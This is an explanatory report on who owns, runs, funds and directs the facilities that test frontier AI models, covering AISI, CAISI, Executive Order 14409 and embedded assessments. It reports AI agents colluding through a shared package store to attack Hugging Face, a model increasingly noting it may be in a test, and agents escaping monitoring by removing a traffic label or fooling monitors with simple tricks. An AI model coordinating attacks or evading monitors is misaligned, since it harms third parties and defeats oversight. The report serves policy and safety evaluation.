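# Public or developer-owned facilities for testing frontier AI

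## What it takes to test a frontier model, and who supplies it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them before release, as do a few government bodies, private groups and nonprofits. They test what a model can do (such as break into a corporate network or help someone make a nerve agent), how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and how well its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. A structured test of any of these things is called an evaluation. Companies and governments now use the results to decide when a model is released and who gets it first, so it matters who runs the evaluations.

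*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what it calls evaluation infrastructure: compute (the chips that run the model), access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the money and agreements that keep all this available from year to year. Testing also requires staff and a safe place to run the model. Most of these could be housed in a government laboratory, a company's data center or an independent institute. The model itself is harder to place because its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A developer that lends out its weights therefore gives away more or less everything, whereas a car maker that lends a car to a crash laboratory still keeps its factory to itself.

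### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is notably good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set out to measure the model's hacking ability.

AISI could not begin testing without the model, and only Anthropic could supply it. Anthropic gave the institute early access, according to a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Access ranges from black-box (the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs) to white-box (the tester can also inspect its internal workings). The version also matters, because when a model refuses to hack, the tester learns that its safeguards work but very little about what a persistent user or someone who stole the model could get out of it once the safeguards fail. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with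 the safeguards weakened or removed.

Testing also requires compute. In a hacking test, the model works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command, possibly for hours. Testers measure this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI plots the average number of steps a model completes against the total tokens it has used, so each score corresponds to a particular number of tokens. A tester who can afford only a tenth as many may stop the model too early and underestimate what it can do.

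To prevent harm, these tests have to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can act without reaching outside systems. For a hacking test, the sandbox also needs targets, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with machines to break into.

The tasks come in two main types. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to Stephenson Harwood's commentary, AISI had an advantage here because it has run the same cyber-skill tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos directly with older models. But these challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, as the technology news site The Decoder explains. AISI therefore also used a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps,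 from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as success. AISI gave the model ten attempts. Mythos Preview took over the full network in three of them, the first model to do so, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never took over the full network but averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a much bigger advance if success means full takeover than if it is measured in steps completed.

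Ten attempts is also a small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development), and that checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. That rise alone could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, which makes a real improvement more likely. A tester would need to run more attempts to determine whether the model had improved, and each attempt uses compute.

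The last step is reporting the results. AISI published its numbers, so outsiders could read and debate them. A tester can also send its findings only to the developer, or classify them, and someone other than the people who ran the test may make that choice.

### Four questions that often pass for one

Different parties can own a testing facility, operate it, fund it, and decide what it tests and publishes, so it helps to ask about each role separately. Arguments about "public" and "private" testing tend to assume that one party fills them all. The US Department of Energy, for example, owns and funds Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, employs the staff and runs the laboratory. Officials call this arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated. Oak Ridge is also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run research body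 that works mainly for its government sponsor.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who pays | Who decides what to test and publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's in-house testing | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| AISI's cyber ranges | UK government | AISI staff | UK taxpayers | AISI, once a developer has granted access to its model |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Government | Contractor | Mostly government | Government sponsor sets the program; contract divides the rest |
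| Outside evaluator testing over a developer's interface | Developer owns the model and servers; evaluator owns its tasks | Evaluator runs the test on the developer's machines | Grants, or fees from the developer | Evaluator, within its agreement with the developer |

The last column matters most to whether a result is credible, but the other three can undermine that credibility. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over testing. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, how, and how the results are scored. Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access that a test runs on. Their example is a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and labeled it, and are listed as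 co-authors on the final report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and nothing in the published record shows that Kenya ran a model.

Adan and colleagues then examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten member institutes in three such joint exercises. They define independence as the ability to choose, run, repeat and publish tests without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure it ran on achieved at most partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, since an evaluator whose provider can cut it off cannot count as fully independent. The definition less easily explains the division of labor in the joint exercises, where the institutes that led each exercise were also the ones that ran the models, even though most members were rich countries.

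The same paper counts a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, since the donor cannot take it back at will during the funded period. Free computing credits from a provider count only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. Assessing an evaluator's funding therefore requires knowing both who pays and whether they can stop paying when they dislike a finding.

### Who supplies the parts today

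Developers supply more of what testing requires than anyone else. They hold the weights, own or rent the compute, and employ teams who test a model throughout its training with fuller access than any outsider gets. They publish selected results in a system card, a document released with the model. Nearly every outside test also depends on the developer to provide at least the model.

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025. CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI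 had signed in 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments. In this announcement, NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the agencies it brought together: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total gives little idea of their depth, since an afternoon of automated questions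 and a month on a cyber range would each count as one evaluation.

CAISI tests frontier models on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put AISI's budget at about $80 million, and the gap shows in what each can supply. AISI has its own ranges and long-running test sets and publishes regularly, while CAISI has the agreements, is closer to the companies and has access to classified work.

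The center has also had an unsettled year. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April, and stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. That month, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports of the publishing ban. At the end of September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Department of Commerce is now making that change across its communications. The press has therefore called the center CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since October. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior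 officials were to move to the White House. By early November, ABC News reported, the center still had no permanent head, and officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office. Authority over the center's work had shifted, though its ownership and funding had not changed.

Private and nonprofit evaluators supply tasks, expertise and independent review. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests for deception, such as hiding actions from the people overseeing the model. Both have tested models before release, which they can do only by arrangement with the developers.

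Test data has its own suppliers, and the table above does not show how they combine public and private work. In July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a program that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. In October Scale, a private company, published DualChem, a set of test questions it wrote in partnership with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from that partnership.

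### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Until June 2026, federal testing of frontier models relied on CAISI's agreements. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which added a second track centered on the security agencies. Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with NIST and several White House offices.

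A classified benchmarking process is meant to assess how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days end at that early release, not at the public launch. A company that plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 would open it to the government on August 2 at the earliest, and the public might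 not get it until much later. An earlier draft would have given agencies 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The administration had little choice. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a president can lawfully create a permit system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

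The order settles only part of one of the four questions. It gives the security agencies authority over the design of the cyber benchmark, and the NSA director makes the final decision on which models count. It does not name CAISI, although it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, a consulting role. It does not specify where the tests should run, whose compute they should use or who should operate the facility. The agencies must fund the work from existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the resources and roles for building the benchmark remain unclear. It also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order's testing provisions cover only hacking, not biological weapons, deception or loss of control.

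The White House announced in early August that the framework had met its deadline, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start to use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Axios has since reported, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that companies can submit closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework does not restrict open models after their release. Critics object to the secrecy of the document, which was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers.

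How voluntary the scheme is in practice is open to dispute. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner and openly hostile to the administration, treats these events as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only. That conclusion is somewhat too strong to rest on two cases, and the export controls drew on powers separate from the order. Still, developers deciding whether to let the government test their next model will bear in mind that it has other ways to hold a model back,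 even though the order gives it no power to license one.

### The question and the three positions

There are three positions on who should own, run and pay for the facilities that test frontier models, and who should decide what happens inside them. The first is that governments should build and fund shared facilities that approved testers can use on equal terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes something similar, a new laboratory in the Commerce Department alongside a stronger CAISI. The second is that testing should stay in the developers' own facilities, where the weights, the compute and the people who know the model already are, and outsiders should come in to take part or to check. The third is that bodies belonging to neither the state nor the developers should run the tests, whoever owns the machines.

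## The case for shared public facilities

One argument for public facilities is that developers have too little financial incentive to test their own models. A developer that spends a month testing its model for hacking skills pays the full cost, while banks, hospitals, governments and even rival developers get much of the benefit. Suppose the test costs $2 million, and the result is worth $1 million to the developer and $10 million to everyone else. A developer that considers only its own finances will skip the test, even though the total benefit far exceeds the cost. Economists call such a result a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to charge everyone who benefits. Companies tend to produce too little of such goods on their own. A bad result also costs the developer sales, which further discourages thorough testing.

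Accidents similarly harm more than those responsible for them. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, compares a catastrophic AI incident to the Three Mile Island accident, which set back nuclear power in general.

However, a test result is a public good only if the public can see it. According to ABC News, CAISI was still not publishing its research in November 2026. Officials can still use its findings, but the banks and hospitals can't learn from them.

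Some tests also require secret information that only a government holds. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a tester must be able to recognize a correct answer, and the people who can do so work with material they cannot freely share with a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and secure computing among the things that no private company can replicate. This concession carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies that CAISI tests. Other tests, such as whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, do not require a security clearance.

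A single public tester can also test different developers' models under the same conditions. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute measured one recent model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes 80% of the time. The horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. If one developer tests at the lower limit and its rival at the higher one, a reader cannot tell from their published scores which model is more capable. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* partly avoids this problem by drawing on the institute's own long-running tests.

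A written protocol that every tester followed would provide much of the benefit of a shared facility without the building, and AISI already offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free. Someone would still have to check that testers followed the protocol.

Finally, a shared facility would spare each tester from building its own and give people outside the big companies somewhere to work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made a similar argument for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers and students computing power and data. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported his warning that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors". The House science committee voted 29–0 to write the program into law. Computing power and data do not give a researcher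 access to an unreleased model, so such a program meets only part of an outside tester's needs.

### What a bigger CAISI would cost

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes to enlarge CAISI into CAISI+, which would remain inside the Commerce Department. CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behavior such as deception, fund research into making models reliable, and handle emergencies. Its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could convene emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

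The memo gives initial estimates of $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It compares these with the costs of existing facilities, such as the $200–300 million a year needed to operate Oak Ridge's main supercomputing center. A policy fellow wrote the memo during a six-month, part-time program, so the estimates are informed but rough.

Even so, the running costs look realistic. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff, and its total annual spending would be roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it spends at most £660,000 (about $850,000) on the same measure. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, without giving the period the money covers (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

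The setup cost is harder to check. The memo proposes a secure cluster of 128 to 512 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run AI models). Even at an assumed $50,000 apiece, 512 GPUs would cost about $26 million, so most of the $155–275 million must be for other things. Security is the most likely explanation, since the memo calls for a core facility that is cut off from outside networks and secure enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the weights.

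AISI instead has priority access to public computers in a national program worth more than £1.5 billion in total, of which AISI's share is only a part. In three months, British startups filed more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours on the same shared resource, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is equivalent to about 7,600 GPUs running continuously for a year, or 15 times the largest cluster in the CAISI+ memo. Priority access lets AISI use the machines ahead of most other users without paying for idle ones, but a shared national supercomputer is a poor place for a developer's most closely guarded weights.

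### Whether the cluster is still big enough

The memo credits other researchers with the hypothesis that a cluster of 128 to 512 processors could verify and evaluate frontier AI. The reasoning is that running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 processors, for example.

Tests have grown much larger since then because models now work as agents on long tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's suite of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, when limited to fewer than 30 million. The institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long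 task and billions for a week-long one.

A rough calculation shows how this affects a small cluster. If each processor handles 1,000 tokens a second, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes, a cluster of 128 processors would handle about 11 billion tokens a day. (The real speed depends heavily on the model.) At that rate, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would take under six hours if each attempt used 2.5 million tokens, and four and a half days if each used 50 million. Twenty week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each and 2 billion tokens per attempt, would take 36 days, which is longer than the 30 days of access that a developer can offer under Executive Order 14409. With 512 processors, they would take nine days.

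The lower end of the memo's range is already too small for the longest tasks. The upper end is still enough for one model at a time, but it might not be enough for two or three, and CAISI has agreements with five developers. Extra processors also do little to speed up any single attempt, because an agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next.

Under the memo's plan for overflow, less sensitive tests would run on the Energy Department's machines. But hacking tests are among those that use the most tokens, and the executive order has since classified the government's benchmark for advanced cyber operations. Much of the work that might have gone to ordinary machines therefore now needs secure ones.

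Tokens are cheap, but a tester doing classified work cannot buy more of them on the open market when a deadline gets close, and has to use the machines already on site. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an unofficial summary of AISI's earlier hacking tests, puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10. A thousand such runs would cost $10,000, or about 0.015% of a yearly budget of $67 million.

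Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are trying to use runs on small budgets to predict what a model would do on a large one, and to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative answer. If they succeed, a cluster of a few hundred processors could stay useful for longer.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its deadline

OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed the executive order. The company asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet-level official. It also asks for classified compute, which could come from CAISI's own machines, another agency or a commercial provider.

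OpenAI wants Congress to require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes to a model or its safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws that cover the same risks.

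The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting this. Without a deadline, an understaffed CAISI could hold up a release for months, which would give it a power to block releases that Congress had chosen not to grant.

But the rule also limits the requirement to the models CAISI has the capacity to evaluate. The blueprint doesn't specify the number of days, but suppose the law allows 30 and CAISI's machines need 20 to evaluate one model thoroughly. If three developers submit models on the same day, by day 30 CAISI will have finished the first, be halfway through the second and not have started the third. Two of the three models could then go on sale without the evaluation the law requires. Congress could therefore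 make the requirement ineffective without repealing it, by keeping CAISI small.

An agency short of time seems more likely to give each model fewer tokens than to miss its deadlines, and that failure would be harder to notice. For the most capable current models, the UK AI Security Institute estimates a time horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. A rushed evaluation would therefore produce a report on time, but with a misleadingly low score. If the agency missed the deadline, everyone would at least know that the model hadn't been tested. Lawmakers who adopt OpenAI's plan could reduce this danger by requiring CAISI to publish the token budget alongside the score.

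The phrase "other constraints" could also cause trouble. A developer that is slow to provide a working version of its model uses up CAISI's time, and the blueprint does not make clear whether CAISI would get that time back. Counting the time only from when CAISI has working access would settle this.

### What Congress has offered so far

CAISI's $10 million a year is far less than either proposal needs. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously backed Obernolte's bill to put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. That is less than a third of the lowest running cost in the CAISI+ memo. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knows how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure.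 Congress would still have to appropriate the money, even if the bill authorized $100 million.

A Senate bill, the *TEST AI Act of 2025*, would build on existing facilities. It would direct NIST to work with the Energy Department on a pilot program of testbeds, defined as facilities or mechanisms for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing. The Energy Department would open its staff and facilities to NIST and other agencies as far as the energy secretary thinks necessary. The bill's supporters are attracted by the department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and long experience with classified work. When Senator Durbin's office (2025) announced the bill, it noted that four of the sponsors lead the Senate's National Labs Caucus and presented the bill as a way to put existing cooperation between NIST and the Energy Department into law.

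The bill is more modest than its name suggests. It covers only AI systems that federal agencies use, and its purpose is to develop standards of measurement, so it would not require any developer to submit an unreleased model. It authorizes no money. The two departments would have 180 days to sign an agreement, then 90 days to appoint a working group of at most ten people, which would have a year to write a strategy. NIST would have to build testbeds that follow the strategy within two years of the bill becoming law. If the earlier steps took all the time allowed, NIST would have about three months to build the testbeds.

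The TEST AI Act may never become law. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee but stalled before a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine. Senators introduced the current bill on May 7, 2025, and in July 2026 PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *TEST AI Act of 2025*, still listed it as only introduced. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

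### Whether government can hire and build fast enough

Skeptics of public facilities doubt that a government can attract the staff it needs or finish the building before the technology has changed. Supporters agree with much of this. In its proposal for a national AI laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists notes that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all federal workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also own shares in AI companies, which complicates a move into government.

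One reply is to change the hiring rules. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the flexible authorities that Congress gave the CHIPS for America semiconductor program, along with short tours of duty for people from industry. AISI is the best evidence that something like this can work. It calls itself a "startup in the government", and its senior staff include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The House bill would instead cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well.

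The national laboratory proposal would instead put the researchers outside the civil service, in a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) working for the Commerce Department. An FFRDC can pay more than an agency. The Federation of American Scientists also expects the freedom to publish to attract researchers, and points out that some industry scientists already take large pay cuts to move to universities. A small version would employ dozens of people for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full-sized one to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

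Both routes are slow. Recent FFRDCs have taken 12 to 18 months to set up after the first public notice. The CAISI+ memo, written in mid-2025, aimed for full capacity by early 2027, with construction of the secure facility starting 12 to 18 months into the plan and full operation from month 18. Even then, this schedule was optimistic, because the memo says the building's security depends on research that nobody has done yet. Congress was still debating $20 million a year in the summer of 2026, so the early 2027 target is out of reach.

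The fastest option is to use secure facilities that already exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the executive order. These centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from developers. Using them would address the complaint about speed better than building new facilities, at least for hacking tests, where the centers have experience.

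None of these remedies addresses the other reason a good researcher might turn down a job at CAISI, which is how the White House treated the center in 2026. A higher salary does not make up for a publishing ban, and researchers could reasonably ask whether a new laboratory under the same department would be treated any better.

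## The case for testing inside developers' own facilities

Developers already have the staff, processors and secure rooms that a government would have to hire, buy and build. Supporters of testing in developers' own facilities see little reason to duplicate these resources.

The most obvious advantage is that the weights stay where they are. Anthropic, for example, runs its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure and has outside testers use an API, an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet. An API also keeps the weights in place, but the developer has to issue access keys, and anyone who steals a key can use it. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access only to public models. A stolen key does more damage if it lets the user retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026),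 in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that testers can have this deeper access at less risk if they work in the developer's building on company laptops.

Testers inside a company can also use its computing power. After OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI gave them for free (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). That is 4% of CAISI's yearly budget.

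Testing inside a developer's facilities can also start earlier. Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before its release, when a bad result is hardest to act on. A developer can test the versions it saves during training while the training continues, so the tests need not delay the release. Some problems are also easier to see during training. In one part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. A tester with only the finished model could measure the final rate but would not know what caused the rise. A model may also learn to stop writing such thoughts down, in which case someone testing only the finished version would not see them.

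Other risks exist only inside the company. Developers use their newest models as agents to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with fewer restrictions than customers' agents. The harm such an agent could do depends on its sandbox, the passwords it can reach, and the monitors (usually other models) that read its activity and flag anything suspicious. A tester elsewhere could ask for a copy of this system, but would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate, and the original changes constantly.

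The Hugging Face attack is a good example. METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. On July 8 OpenAI started a large hacking test with agents running on several models, including Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found that they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. A test of the model alone would not have included the package store. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident. That seems right, but Apollo has since taken on embedded work itself. Nobody knows whether an outside evaluator working in OpenAI's office would have noticed the package store either.

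The developer is also best placed to fix a fault. When METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed subagents (helpers that an agent launches to do part of its work), Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. Developers also have a financial reason to look for such faults. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and cost it a great deal. This weakens the argument that developers gain too little from testing to do enough of it, at least for accidents in their own systems. But Hugging Face was also harmed, and it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

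These arguments do not apply to every test. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluating a finished model before release typically requires only an API, and the UK AI Security Institute measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability on its own cyber ranges. The case for working inside the company is much stronger for risks that come from how the company trains and uses its models.

### What an embedded assessor does

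In an embedded assessment, as Charnock and colleagues define it, an independent evaluator usually works in the developer's offices and has much the same access to its internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. The developer keeps infrastructure authority, but the evaluator should have a large share of design authority.

The developer and the outside assessor first agree in writing on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection. The assessor then gets roughly the same permissions as employees who do similar risk assessments. If the assessor asks for more, the developer should either agree or give a specific reason for refusing. In return, the developer can vet assessors, log what they do on its systems and check what they take out of the building.

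Assessors gather evidence from documents, staff and their own tests, and use each source to check the others. Suppose a company's records show that its monitors catch 80% of harmful actions. An assessor can read how the company arrived at that figure, ask the engineers which agents the monitors skip, and deliberately make an agent misbehave to see whether anyone gets an alert.

Monitoring is one of three areas the proposal covers. Assessors would check whether the monitors cover all the important activity and detect harmful actions, and whether someone reviews the alerts in time to prevent harm. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A high coverage figure can be accurate even when the most dangerous traffic is unmonitored,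 and outsiders have little chance of discovering this from the figure alone.

Assessors would also test the limits a developer places on its agents. They could instruct a capable model to break out of a sandbox the company uses, or check whether an agent can obtain passwords or computing power its task does not need. Charnock and colleagues knew of no one who had tried this kind of embedded assessment, although it is the most directly relevant to the sandbox escapes of 2026.

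The proposal's third area is alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Assessors would test versions saved during training, look for training tasks that reward cheating, and ask staff whether current methods will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now. Assessors would need expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's, and few outside organizations have such people to spare.

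Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay permanently because a company's models and monitors change so fast that findings soon go out of date. They compare this to nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

### What developers have promised

The developers' published safety frameworks allow for outside testing but leave the decision to the developer. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations by its own staff and by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase for external evaluations, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock et al.). A developer could therefore do all its testing in-house without breaking its own policy.

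This vagueness extends well beyond testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Still, a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the gap does not come from scientific difficulty.

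The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, gives advice on how to test in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. For example, the Forum recommends using several kinds of prompt for the same task and examining both intended use and deliberate misuse. In-house and outside teams could both follow this advice, and it does not commit any member to letting outside testers in. The Forum also published a report on third-party assessments in 2025, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a sign that outside evaluation is becoming more important in managing risk.

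Developers made firmer promises in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside reviewers with ongoing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-level access soon afterward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasoning. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

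### Outsiders who have already worked inside

The first embedded assessment took place before these pledges. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Besides the missing subagents, the employee found that the system covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that an agent could remove the label and escape monitoring by changing a single setting. Simple tricks also reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors had been warned about the attack.

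METR called the labeling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that some faults can be found only from inside. But in three weeks one outsider found several weaknesses that the company's own staff had missed, which is evidence against leaving the testing to them.

Later assessments have involved more people, and the newest are due to last longer. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, has joined METR in two of them. OpenAI's current program includes Apollo, which is sending six people, and a research group called Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two groups' plans.

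| Developer | Assessors | Length | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One METR employee | Three weeks, March 2026 | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Several new weaknesses |
| OpenAI | Two METR employees, one from Redwood | Six days, July–August 2026 | Agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack | Account of how the agents organized the attack |
| OpenAI | One METR employee, one from Redwood | Three weeks, published October 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | Several new weaknesses |
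| Anthropic | Six METR employees | Ongoing, announced October 2026 | Risk assessment | METR is to publish results |
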